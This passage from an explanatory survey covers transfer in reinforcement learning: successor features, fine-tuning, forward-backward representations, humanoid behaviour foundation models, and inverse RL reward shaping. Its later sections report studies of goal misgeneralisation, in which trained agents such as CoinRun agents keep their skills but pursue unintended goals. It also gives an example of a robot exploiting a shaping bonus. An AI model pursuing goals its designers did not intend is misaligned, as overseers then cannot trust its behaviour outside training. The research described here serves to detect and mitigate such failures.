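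*Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) gives the dynamics their own weights by assuming that the transition probabilities in every environment are a weighted mixture of shared components, such as one for calm air and one for strong wind. Its error bound includes a term for the difference between the old and new dynamics, which is zero when the two match. The stored predictions use the new dynamics only for the first step, so the error can grow if the conditions are very different.

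On grid tasks with new combinations of reward and dynamics, the method reached 93.6% policy accuracy, compared with 86.7% for a standard version of successor features. The same network reached 91.3% when trained with varied dynamics but only one reward, and 86.8% when only the reward varied. Most of the gain in this test therefore came from experience with different dynamics. As with other contexts, the agent must receive the new weights or infer them.

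### Planning with a world model

An agent with a world model can predict the results of many possible action sequences, score them with the new reward and choose the best, so it doesn't depend on its old policies in this way. It could find the hat three steps away even if all its old policies made it stand still, as long as the model had learned what happens when the agent walks.

Barreto, Hou and colleagues describe successor features as a compromise between planning with a model and ordinary value learning. Planning can adapt to any reward that can be expressed in terms of the model's predictions, but it takes more computation. With four possible actions, there are about a million ten-step sequences to consider, although practical planners examine only some of them. An agent that uses successor features from two old policies, with the same four actions, calculates only eight dot products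 per step.

A model also has to be accurate in the states the agent visits under the new reward, because a planner tends to exploit the model's errors. If the model's encoder ignores colour because the old reward didn't depend on it, the planner can't look for red objects when the new reward requires them. Predicting more of the world avoids this problem but makes the model more vulnerable to distractors.

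### Reusable skills

A *skill* is a policy for part of a task, such as opening a door. The usual formal version is an *option*, which Sutton, Precup and Singh introduced in 1999. It consists of a policy, the states in which the agent may start it and a rule for when it ends. In an example from a course at McGill University (2025), a robot already has controllers for moving its joints to a position, picking up objects and searching with its camera, but must still learn to coordinate them. If each skill lasts ten steps, the agent makes only ten decisions in a task of 100 steps.

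*Convergence and stability of Q-learning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested whether such skills help when the goal moves. One part of the agent set subgoals and another learned to reach them. After training on a first goal, the agent learned a second in about 6,816 episodes, 21% fewer than the 8,620 needed by an agent that started from scratch. This comparison excludes the episodes spent on the first goal, so pretraining is worthwhile only if the skills are useful for several later goals, or if the agent needed to learn the first goal anyway. The experiment covers only one pair of goals, and skills learned for one goal could in principle bias an agent against another.

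Skills and successor features can be used together. Barreto, Hou and colleagues report that a simulated four-legged robot that had learned to walk in three directions could then walk in any direction by combining those three skills.

### Fine-tuning

The simplest way to reuse an agent is to keep its network and continue training with the new reward, which often works. In *Task Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning-based NAS Agents through Transfer Learning* (2024), agents learned to design neural networks for one image-processing task and then continued on another. They beat agents trained from scratch in almost every case. *Actor-Mimic* (2015) reports that pretraining on several Atari games saved up to 5 million frames in Breakout, Star Gunner and Video Pinball, or about four days of computing at the time. In Robotank, however, the same pretraining seemed to slow learning.

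A value function from the old task can be worse than none. In the four-room experiment, Q-learning did significantly better when Barreto, Dabney and colleagues erased its value estimates each time the reward changed than when they kept them. The old estimates strongly favoured actions suited to the previous reward, and the agent had to unlearn them first.

Pretrained value functions can be unhelpful even when an agent only moves from recorded data to live practice. *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (2026) compared pretrained and randomly initialised value functions on six tasks, pairing both with the same pretrained policy. Pretraining the value function helped little or not at all, and it made learning worse on several tasks. Jeen likewise found that agents pretrained on a small set of random movements and then fine-tuned on better data did no better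 after 250,000 training steps than agents that learned from the better data alone.

Fine-tuning can also destroy a good policy. *ADEPT* (2026) describes a simulated robot hand that had learned to turn objects to a desired orientation. When training continued with PPO on a new task, success at turning objects fell to 0% within a few updates. *ADEPT* attributes the collapse to several mismatches, including the new reward and additional observations. Making the policy's updates smaller prevented the collapse. Retraining the value network before changing the policy made learning faster and more stable, but was not what prevented the collapse.

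### When pretraining makes an agent worse

*Negative transfer* occurs when a pretrained agent does worse on a new task than an agent trained only on that task, with the same amount of practice on it. He and Xu stress the equal practice because a pretrained agent can improve during fine-tuning and still do worse than it would have without pretraining.

*Reset & Distill* (2024) shows that learning one task can make another harder to learn. In the Meta-World robot-arm tasks, PPO and soft actor-critic each learned from scratch to push an object past a wall, with almost 100% success in 3 million steps. But if the agent had first learned to sweep an object into a hole, its success at pushing past the wall stayed much lower with every method tested. The paper's remedy is to reset the network before each new task and afterwards copy what it has learned into a second network that retains all the tasks.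 This keeps the old skills but doesn't use them to learn the new one.

Broader training can turn harmful transfer into useful transfer. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Sharing Corrections across Tasks*, started with a robot policy that had learned 130 simulated tasks by imitation. They kept it fixed and used reinforcement learning to train a second network, the editor, to correct its actions. They then tested the editor on 18 tasks for which it had received no training. Without an editor, the policy succeeded in 23.3% of attempts. The table shows how one type of editor changed the outcomes, as shares of all attempts:

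| Tasks used to train the editor | Failure became success | Success became failure | Success with editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5% | 22.8% | 1.0% |
| 16 | 15.8% | 16.5% | about 23% |
| 112 | 36.8% | 10.2% | 50.0% |

The editor trained on two tasks succeeded 93.5% of the time on those two, so its training results gave no sign that it would do harm on other tasks. Two other types of editor, penalised for large corrections, did better still after training on 112 tasks, with success rates of 53.7% and 57.6%.

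These gains partly reflect a weak starting point. In the tests, the original policy chose five actions at a time instead of its usual eight. With eight, it succeeded in about 41% of attempts without any editor, and the three editors trained on 112 tasks beat this by only 7 to 17 points. For the type of editor in the table, one fixed correction, averaged over the training tasks, worked nearly as well as the editor. Giving any of the three editors the wrong instruction changed its success rate by less than 2 points. The editors had learned corrections to the robot's movements that were useful for many goals, but the knowledge of what each goal required still had to come from the original policy.

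## Can one agent be pretrained to pursue any reward?

The editors in the last experiment did not have to handle goals because the original policy had already learned 130 tasks. A more ambitious plan is to train an agent before a task is chosen and give it the reward afterwards. The agent's network then needs an input that describes the reward, and the form of that input limits which rewards the agent can pursue.

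### Goals as inputs

The simplest description is a goal state $g$, such as the puck lying on a particular spot. In 2015, Schaul and colleagues proposed the *universal value function* $Q(s,a,g)$, a single network that estimates the return for every goal. If nearby goals require similar actions, the network can also generalise to goals it wasn't trained on.

Early in training, the agent almost never reaches its goal and so learns little. Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced *hindsight relabelling* in 2017, which lets the agent learn from these failures by treating the outcome it reached as the goal. Peng and colleagues did this with their puck-pushing arm, using the place where the puck stopped as the goal. In *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, Touati and Ollivier (2021) used 148 positions on the screen of the video game Ms. Pac-Man as goals and found that a deep Q-network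 learned nothing without relabelling.

Many rewards don't correspond to a goal state. An agent trained to reach goal states can't be given tasks such as "reach that spot but keep off the wet patch", "go to whichever of these two spots is nearer" or "take the large reward far away unless the small one nearby is worth more". It also can't be given a reward that varies from step to step, such as one for running at a certain speed.

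### Reward weights as inputs

Successor features can express more rewards, because they describe a reward by its weights $w$ on a list of features. In the previous section, however, the agent had only a few stored policies to choose from. Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Successor Features Approximators*, train one network for a whole range of policies. If $\pi_z$ is the best policy for weights $z$, the network predicts its successor features $\psi(s,a,z)$, and the value of that policy under weights $w$ is

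$$Q(s,a,w,z) = \psi(s,a,z)^\top w$$

For a new task $w$, the agent can set $z = w$ and use the network's policy for that task, as a universal value function would. It can also compare the policies for the tasks it trained on, which is called generalised policy improvement. The paper's error bound has one term for the distance between $z$ and $w$ and another for the network's error at $z$. Setting $z = w$ makes the first term zero, but the network may be less accurate there than on its training tasks, whose policies may be less suitable for $w$.

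Someone still has to supply the features. If each goal needs its own feature, a table top needs infinitely many.

### Forward-backward representations

Touati and Ollivier's method, *forward-backward representations* (FB), learns the features too. It starts from the *successor measure*, which extends Dayan's successor representation to continuous states:

$$M^\pi(s,a,X) = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \Pr(s_{t+1} \in X \mid s, a, \pi)$$

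This is the expected discounted time the agent spends in a region $X$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following policy $\pi$. As with Dayan's matrix, multiplying it by the reward in each state and summing over all states gives the policy's value.

Storing this number for every pair of states and every policy is impossible, so FB approximates it as a product of two lists of $d$ numbers:

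$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,ds') \approx F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')\,\rho(ds')$$

The forward network $F$ describes where the agent will go, and the backward network $B$ describes a state $s'$ it may reach. The distribution $\rho$ gives the share of training data at each state, so $F^\top B$ measures how much time the policy spends at $s'$ relative to how common $s'$ is in the data.

Now suppose somebody announces a reward $r$. The value of policy $\pi_z$ is

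$$Q_r^{\pi_z}(s,a) = F(s,a,z)^\top z_r, \qquad z_r = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho}\bigl[r(s)\,B(s)\bigr]$$

The whole reward has been reduced to the *task vector* $z_r$, which is the average of reward times backward features over states in the data. FB defines its policies as

$$\pi_z(s) = \arg\max_a F(s,a,z)^\top z$$

If $z = z_r$, the quantity that this policy maximises is its own value function under $r$, so in every state it takes the action with the highest such value. By the Bellman equation, such a policy is optimal. If the factorisation were exact, the agent could therefore find the best policy for any bounded reward by computing one average.

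For example, suppose an agent moves one position clockwise or anticlockwise around a clock face with 12 positions, and $B(s)$ gives the position's horizontal and vertical coordinates, so twelve o'clock is (0, 1) and three o'clock is (1, 0). If the data cover all positions equally and the only reward is 1 at three o'clock, the task vector is (1/12, 0). The agent then acts as if the reward were highest at three o'clock and fell steadily towards nine, so it takes the shorter way round to three. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2022) uses this kind of example to show that two good features can replace one feature per goal, however many positions the circle has.

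Task vectors can also be combined. To reach one state and avoid another, the agent can use $B(\text{target}) - \lambda B(\text{forbidden})$, where $\lambda$ sets how bad the forbidden state is. Touati and Ollivier show successful routes for such tasks in mazes and Ms. Pac-Man, and for reaching the nearer of two targets.

### Learning without a reward

The successor measure satisfies a Bellman equation in which arriving in a state plays the part of the reward. Training reduces the squared error in this equation:

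$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl(F(s,a,z)^\top B(s^+) - \gamma \bar F(s',a',z)^\top \bar B(s^+)\bigr)^2\Bigr] - 2\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')\bigr]$$

Here $s'$ is the recorded next state, $a'$ is the action $\pi_z$ would take there, and $s^+$ is an unrelated state drawn from the data. The bars mark slowly updated copies that stay fixed during this update. The first part makes the prediction for $s^+$ agree with the discounted prediction from one step later. The second part raises the prediction for the state the agent reached. The network learns from every recorded step because each one reaches some state, whereas a goal-conditioned agent without relabelling learns mostly from rare successes.

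Each round of training has three steps:

1. Draw a random task vector $z$, a batch of recorded transitions and a separate batch of states.
2. Update $F$ and $B$ to reduce the loss above, with an extra term that keeps the features in $B$ from duplicating one another.
3. If actions are continuous, update a policy network to choose actions with a high $F(s,a,z)^\top z$.

### How close it comes to training on the reward

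Touati, Rapin and Ollivier tested FB on 13 tasks involving a maze and three simulated robots (Walker, Cheetah and Quadruped). The training data came from three datasets in ExORL, a collection of recordings made by agents that explored without a task. Each dataset used a different exploration method. After training, the agent received 10,000 states labelled with rewards (in the maze, just the goal) and had to act without further learning.

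FB was compared with TD3, a standard algorithm, which was trained separately for each task on the same recordings with the rewards added. FB reached 81% of TD3's score on average, and 85% on the data from RND, a method that seeks out unfamiliar states. These percentages show how much performance is lost by not knowing the reward in advance. A high percentage doesn't necessarily mean good behaviour, because TD3 also did badly where the recordings were poor.

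Universal successor features performed worse, and their performance depended on the choice of features. The best of ten choices, Laplacian features, reached 74%. These features change slowly as an agent moves through the environment. Features from an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct the state, failed in the maze. The state there was already a pair of coordinates, and a weighted sum of two coordinates is always highest at an edge, so no weights can send the agent to a goal in the middle.

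### Humanoids

A simulated humanoid that moves at random mostly falls over, so exploration alone yields little useful data. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) therefore guides FB with 29 hours of recorded human movement. Its algorithm, FB-CPR, turns each of 8,902 clips into a task vector by averaging $B$ over the clip's states. A discriminator network learns to distinguish a clip's states from those the agent visits when given that clip's vector. The policy maximises $F^\top z$ plus a bonus for reaching states that the discriminator classifies as coming from the clip. The agent trains in the simulator throughout, and the clips don't need to include motor commands.

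They called the resulting model Meta Motivo and tested it on 45 rewards, 50 poses and 990 new clips. The table compares it with agents that trained for each task separately:

| Test | Single-task agents | Meta Motivo | Larger version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | 250 | 152 | 180 |
| Poses reached | 98% | 48% | 66% |
| New clips followed | 94% | 83% | 84% |

The smaller model averaged 73.4% of the best single-task agent's score across all the measures. It was weakest on poses, and on rewards it averaged 61% of TD3's return. The comparison slightly favours TD3 because its scores are the best of five training runs, while Meta Motivo's are averages.

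Meta Motivo also compared better with TD3 in human judgements than in returns. Fifty people watched clips of both agents and judged that the two solved the reward tasks about equally often, but they found Meta Motivo more human-like in 83% of cases and TD3 in 4%. A reward for moving forwards doesn't depend on posture, so TD3 can move in strange ways if that increases its return, while the recorded movements bias Meta Motivo towards moving like the people in them. This bias is a disadvantage in tasks unlike the recordings. Meta Motivo had trouble with movements on the ground, and its falling and standing sometimes looked unnatural.

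In *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) brought the method to a real Unitree G1 humanoid. They added domain randomisation, gave the policy a history of its sensor readings, and penalised movements that could damage the robot. Using one network, the robot followed dances, moved into requested poses, and walked, sat or crouched according to a reward. Adding two rewards together made it walk backwards with its arms raised. It also got up by itself after people dragged it to the ground.

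These robot results are demonstrations without success rates. In simulation, Li and colleagues compared BFM-Zero with a version that saw the full state and was trained and tested without randomisation. BFM-Zero was 2% worse at following movements, 11% worse at reaching poses and 26% worse at earning rewards. They didn't compare it with agents trained for a single task, so these figures aren't comparable with Meta Motivo's.

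One likely reason for the larger loss on rewards is that BFM-Zero estimates the task vector from a random sample of states. For a reward that asks the robot to stay in place, some samples gave vectors that led to very poor behaviour. Li and colleagues suspect that randomised physics makes the training data more varied, so a small sample represents it less well.

Three papers from October 2026 extend what a reward can refer to. BFM-Zero measures everything relative to the robot's body, so its learned goals can't include a place in the room or a compass direction. *BeJEPA* (2026) adds both, and reports better results than BFM-Zero retrained with the same position data. *P-BFM* (2026) adds terrain perception, which Meta Motivo and BFM-Zero lack. *I-BFM* (2026) includes objects in pretraining, so a reward can prompt the robot to carry, push or kick them without further training.

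### Actions missing from the data

Unlike Meta Motivo, which can try actions in the simulator, some agents learn only from recordings. Jeen shows that FB, when trained this way, overvalues actions that the recordings don't contain. The cause is the action $a'$ in the training loss, which the policy chooses for its high estimated value even if nobody took that action in that state. Suppose a recorded action is worth 5 and the network estimates its value correctly, but the network estimates 9 for an unrecorded action worth 2. The policy picks the unrecorded action, the value of 9 spreads to earlier states, and no data correct it.

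In Jeen's maze experiments, FB's predicted values rose as the datasets became smaller and less varied, while the returns it actually earned were low. The remedy, borrowed from earlier work on learning from recordings, adds a penalty to the loss:

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\Bigl[\mathbb{E}_{s}\bigl[\max_a F(s,a,z)^\top z\bigr] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\bigl[F(s,a,z)^\top z\bigr]\Bigr]$$

The first term lowers the highest value in each state, and the second raises the values of recorded actions. In the example, the guess of 9 falls until it is no higher than the estimated value of the recorded action. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.

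Jeen tested this *conservative* version on a maze dataset from which every leftward move had been deleted. Ordinary FB reached neither of two targets, while conservative FB reached both by combining moves that were in the data. Conservative FB also did better overall on ExORL, and its advantage grew as the dataset shrank. However, the conservative agent avoids an unrecorded action even when it would be the best one.

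Varied data doesn't fully replace practice. Tirinzoni and colleagues recorded all 30 million steps their humanoid had experienced and trained another FB agent on the recording, with a different safeguard against overvalued actions. This second agent did substantially worse than the one that had practised.

### Misreading the state or the task

FB uses observations in two places, and Jeen tested each separately by adding noise to the simulated Walker's readings. When only $F$ and the policy received noisy readings, the agent misjudged its current state. When only $B$ received them, the agent had accurate readings of its current state but misidentified the task.

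An agent pretrained to pursue any reward can misread its task at deployment, a problem that an agent trained on one fixed reward doesn't have. Suppose the reward is for running fast, but each observation shows only the robot's posture. A fast and a slow robot in the same posture then have identical backward features, so the task vector averages their rewards and describes a preference for certain postures. Jeen's remedy is to give $F$, $B$ and the policy a memory, so that they can work out the speed from a short history.

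### What the task vector leaves out

Even with perfect data and sensors, $d$ numbers can't describe every reward. On the clock face, suppose there are rewards of 1 at twelve and six o'clock. Their coordinates cancel, so the task vector is (0, 0) and the agent behaves as if there were no reward. If the rewards are at twelve and three instead, the vector points halfway between them, and the agent walks back and forth between one and two o'clock, where it earns nothing.

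Touati and Ollivier saw a mild form of this in a maze. With $d = 25$, the agent often stopped right next to its goal, and with $d = 75$ its map of values was much sharper. They expect FB to learn broad, long-range patterns first and to blur local detail. In Ms. Pac-Man, FB did better as $d$ increased, and at the best setting it matched the agent trained on goals. However, they had given $B$ only the character's position on the screen, so this setup works only for rewards that depend on position alone.

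Another remedy is to compute the vector in stages. According to *A Survey of Behavior Foundation Model* (2025), FB-AWARE first encodes the reward coarsely, then computes finer features that depend on the coarse encoding. The agent can then use the vector's limited dimensions for details that matter for that kind of task.

### What anyone can guarantee for all rewards

Touati and Ollivier prove that an exact FB representation yields an optimal policy for every bounded reward, and that such a representation exists in a finite environment if $d$ is large enough. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) show in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that $d$ must be at least the number of state–action pairs to represent the successor measures exactly. The clock face has 12 positions and two actions, so it needs 24 dimensions, and a robot with continuous joint angles needs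 infinitely many.

With fewer dimensions, there are always some rewards for which the error in the predicted optimal value is arbitrarily large. In the clock example, if the rewards at twelve and six are a million each, the task vector is still (0, 0), so the predicted value is still zero. The guarantee then covers only rewards that are weighted sums of the $d$ learned features, which is the same kind of guarantee that universal successor features have.

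If the representations are approximate, with $F^\top B$ off by at most $\epsilon$ on average, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the policy's return is at most $3\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ below optimal. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the correct values of $F^\top B$ average 100, so an error of 1% means $\epsilon = 1$. The bound is then 300, which is more than the largest possible loss of 100.

Training may also not find the best representation of a given size. The policies depend on $F$, and $F$ has to predict what those policies do, so each update to $F$ changes what it has to predict. Zheng and colleagues prove that the usual argument for convergence, in which each update shrinks the error by a factor of $\gamma$, doesn't apply. In a test with three states and three actions, FB still had clear errors after 100,000 training steps.

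The proposed *one-step FB* method predicts only where the data-collecting policy would go. This target stays fixed, and in the small test the errors fell below one in a million. The agent then picks the action with the highest value under the new reward, assuming that the data-collecting policy acts afterwards. It therefore improves on that policy by one step, much like generalised policy improvement with a single stored policy. It can miss behaviour that takes several rounds of improvement to find.

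Zheng and colleagues compared the two on ten sets of tasks, five of which appear below. The first three rows are average returns with a maximum of 1,000, and the last two are success rates in per cent:

| Tasks | FB | One-step FB | Best of five other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 400 | 379 | 619 |
| Cheetah | 271 | 378 | 187 |
| Quadruped | 246 | 645 | 546 |
| Four-legged robot in a large maze | 25 | 30 | 34 |
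| Robot arm moving a cube | 2 | 3 | 30 |

One-step FB scored higher than FB on eight of the ten sets, though often by less than the variation between training runs. FB's extra rounds of improvement therefore brought little benefit, perhaps because its training is unstable. Neither version could reliably move a cube, and no method tested succeeded in more than 34% of attempts on any of the six goal-reaching sets. Some of the better methods on these sets explicitly learn a distance to the goal during pretraining, which may help them.

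Some objectives aren't rewards. A user might want a robot to divide its time equally between two rooms, which no reward for being in a room can enforce, because the robot could earn just as much by staying in one. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) shows that FB can miss the best policy for such objectives when that policy has to choose actions at random, and proposes a version of FB that includes random policies.

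## Why can an agent keep its skill in a new environment but pursue the wrong goal?

An agent trained on one fixed reward can still pursue the wrong goal, even though it has no task vector to misinterpret. Training shapes its behaviour only in the situations it encounters, so in other situations it may use its skills for something its designers didn't intend. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*.

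An agent can keep its skill but pursue the wrong goal when its training environments don't distinguish that goal from the intended one. In the video game CoinRun, where the coin always lies at the far right, a reward for touching the coin and a reward for reaching the end of the level would favour the same behaviour. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a general version for two goals that have the same optimal policies in every training environment but conflict in some new one. If training may produce any capable agent that is optimal in the training environments, it may produce one that pursues the wrong goal in the new environment. The proof doesn't establish how likely that is.

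### The moved coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained PPO agents on 100,000 CoinRun levels for 200 million steps, then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agents still dodged the obstacles and got to the end of the level, but generally ran past the coin.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* with 50,000 test levels. Their agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of them, only slightly more often than a player that only moves and jumps to the right at random, which collected it in 55.50% because the coin often lies on the way. In some levels the trained agent reached the end and kept jumping against the wall, with the missed coin visible behind it.

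When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents missed it far less often in testing, and adding more such levels helped further. The original 100,000 levels varied in almost everything except the coin's position, so the agent had no reason to distinguish the coin from the end of the level.

The two goals needn't match perfectly in training. In another of the paper's experiments, an agent collects keys in a maze and spends them to open chests, and only opening a chest earns a reward. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. Test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. It sometimes tried to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the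 screen. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents tend to learn a substitute goal like this when it is easier to learn than the intended one, for instance because the agent encounters keys more often than it opens chests.

### Lost skill, a bad reward or the wrong goal?

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment that distinguishes pursuing the wrong goal from losing skill. An agent must visit coloured spheres in an order it doesn't know, and in training it can follow an expert that knows the order. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it lost its skill and got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent crossed the terrain as well as before, but it followed the bot and was penalised repeatedly. An agent that stood still or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or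 1, so the agent's skill made its result worse. The agent could observe its past rewards, so it had the information it needed to stop following the bot.

This failure is different from a misspecified reward. If the designers of CoinRun had wanted the agent to collect coins but had rewarded it for reaching the end of the level, an agent that ignored coins would earn the maximum return. In the actual experiment, the reward was correct, and the agent that ignored coins earned a low return.

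Return alone can't identify the fault. An agent can get a high return even if the reward is bad, or if it has learned a wrong goal that the tests never separate from the right one. A low return also has several possible causes. Suppose one agent heads for the coin but dies on the way in 41% of levels, while another runs to the end and passes through the coin in 59%. Their returns are the same, but the first needs practice at jumping and the second needs training on levels where the coin has been moved. Telling them apart requires looking at where each agent goes when it misses the coin.

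Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test of whether an agent is pursuing a goal, based on earlier work by Orseau and colleagues. It compares how probable the agent's path is under two hypotheses. Either the agent is heading for an unspecified square of the grid, with occasional random moves, or it is following a fixed table of reactions to whatever is in front of it. On paths that went efficiently to the goal's old position, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that the agent was pursuing a goal. On paths that began with aimless wandering, it gave 0.07. But the paths were scripted and the grid was small, and the calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments.

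Another option is to use a policy whose rules a person can read. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains decision trees as policies. In a gridworld where the goal was always in the top right corner, the tree showed that the agent had solved that one layout without learning to seek the goal.

### Does the agent have a goal at all?

Shah and colleagues attribute a goal to an agent if its behaviour achieves that goal well, whether or not the agent represents the goal internally. Several goals can then fit the same behaviour. The CoinRun agent might be moving right, or it might be heading for the tall wall at the end of each level. Langosco and colleagues distinguished these goals by making the wall permeable. The agent went through and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. But the value network that had guided its training gave the highest values to positions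 just in front of the wall, so the agent's behaviour and its value network fitted different goals.

Some apparent goals depend on a crude cue. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time, as though it preferred colour to shape. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler version of this maze. Screens produce yellow by combining a red and a green channel, so an agent can find a yellow line through either one. When the test offered a green line instead of a red one, many agents chose the line over the yellow gem, while others still chose the gem. The agents had the same training procedure and differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the training levels. The apparent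 preference for colour partly reflected which channel an agent happened to rely on. In a version without background textures, an agent's choice between a green and a red line accounted for 56% of the variation in how often it chose the gem over the red line.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) also found evidence of something more like a goal. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, they examined a network that had learned to find cheese in the top right part of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, depending partly on how far away the cheese was. They found 11 channels that tracked the cheese's position. By changing just one of 32,768 internal values, they could often send the agent to a place they chose, without retraining it. The network therefore contains something that works like a movable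 target, although the method couldn't send the agent everywhere.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether agents' choices are consistent. They trained 108 agents to reach either one object or one object followed by another, then tested them on choices between pairs of objects, most of them new combinations. A single score per object, fitted for each agent, predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73% of held-out pairs. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted after the second. But the scores could come from adding up cues, since Brown and Young's model predicts them quite well by giving each colour and shape a value. Their agents generally followed shape more than colour, the opposite of the earlier maze result, which is another reason not to expect all agents to share one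 preference.

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no objective measurement can determine which goal an agent is pursuing. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might be pursuing that piece, any cheese or any food, and the answer depends on which descriptions the observer considers. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) likewise notes that Orseau and colleagues' test measures only how well the description "agent" fits.

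For someone deploying an agent, the most useful description of its goal is the one that predicts its behaviour in the next environment. "Moves right" predicted what happened at the permeable wall, whereas "seeks the coin" would not have. But Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results mean that a description that fits one trained agent may be wrong for another, even if the designers repeat the training exactly.

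### Training on levels with high regret

Adding levels with moved coins works if designers know that the coin's position matters. Armstrong and colleagues tried to do without that knowledge by using their proprietary algorithm, ACE, which compares unlabelled images from the new levels with the training data and proposes two rewards. A person then picked the correct reward after seeing one image for each. After further training on that reward, the agent collected the moved coin in 71.70% of levels. An agent that maximised the average of both rewards, without human choice, collected it in 65.42%. Both agents had practised in the new levels, so these results don't show zero-shot generalisation.

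Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, look for the revealing levels automatically. The *regret* of a policy in a level $c$ is the return it gives up compared with the best policy for that level:

$$G(\pi;c) = \max_{\pi'} V_{\pi',c} - V_{\pi,c}$$

An adversary chooses levels where the current policy has high regret, and the agent trains on those levels. Ideally, this produces the policy that minimises the largest regret.

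Suppose cheese is worth 1 and lies in the corner of the maze in 99% of training levels. An agent that always goes to the corner earns 0.99 on average (ignoring discounting), so training that gets within 0.01 of the best average may stop there. In the other 1% of levels, the agent's regret (the best possible return minus its own) is 1, so an adversary that picks levels to maximise regret would choose those. If a policy's largest regret is at most 0.01, it is within 0.01 of the best return in every level, however common that level is at deployment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove both parts of this argument in general, assuming that the agent can see the whole level.

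Training to maximise the worst-case return, as in a robust MDP, doesn't give the same protection. If walls seal off the cheese in one level, every policy earns 0 there, so all policies have the same worst case. Regret in that level is also 0, so an adversary that maximises regret gains nothing by choosing it.

They tested the idea in three gridworlds. In the first, the cheese was usually in the corner of the training mazes, and in the second it was usually on a dish. The third was a version of keys and chests. Agents trained with ordinary domain randomisation pursued the wrong goal until about 10% of training levels separated the two goals in the first and third gridworlds, and about 1% in the second. The regret-based methods needed fewer of these levels, and in the first gridworld all of them produced agents that learned the right goal at 1%. The best method, ACCEL, keeps a store of levels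 with high regret and makes small edits to them. When it received the exact regret, it was robust in all three gridworlds at every proportion tested, down to 0.001%.

But calculating the exact regret required a program that solved each maze, and such a program is rarely available. The practical version replaces the best possible return with the highest return the agent has ever achieved in that level. In the keys and chests task, this version of ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation. The agent seldom achieved a high return by chance in levels with few chests, so the method underestimated its regret there.

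The adversary must also be able to produce levels that reveal the wrong goal. When the original training set contained none, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create them. The reward must also be correct in those levels, but designers may not have thought about such unusual cases.

### Rewards learned from demonstrations

Designers sometimes don't write a reward at all but infer one from an expert's behaviour, which is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. The ambiguity is then in the reward itself, because many rewards explain the same demonstrations. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, describe a large family of them. Take any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a *potential*, and add its discounted change to the reward:

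$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over an episode without end, the added terms cancel except for the first (if $\Phi$ is bounded):

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\bigl[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

Extra rewards based on potentials are a safe way to speed up learning because they change every policy's return from a given start by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. Ng and colleagues prove that any other extra reward may change the best policy unless one knows more about the environment. For instance, a robot that earns a bonus for every step towards its target, and loses nothing for steps away, may learn to walk back and forth.

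The cancellation holds under any dynamics if the reward uses the state the agent actually reaches. It fails if the learned reward depends only on the current state and action, because the old dynamics are built into that reward. Suppose a robot stands at a fork where the left path leads to a room worth 10 and the right path to a dead end worth 0, with $\gamma = 0.9$. If $\Phi$ is the value of each state, the fork has a potential of 9. The learned reward is then 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 for going left and 0.9 × 0 − 9 = −9 for going right, which is consistent with an expert that goes left. If someone swaps the two rooms, the learned reward still penalises going right by 9, so the robot goes left into the dead end.

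Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by learning the reward and the potential separately. Their method, AIRL, trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's steps from those of a policy, while the policy learns to produce steps that the classifier mistakes for the expert's. The classifier calculates the probability that a step is the expert's as

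$$D = \frac{e^{f}}{e^{f}+\pi(a \mid s)}, \qquad f(s,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

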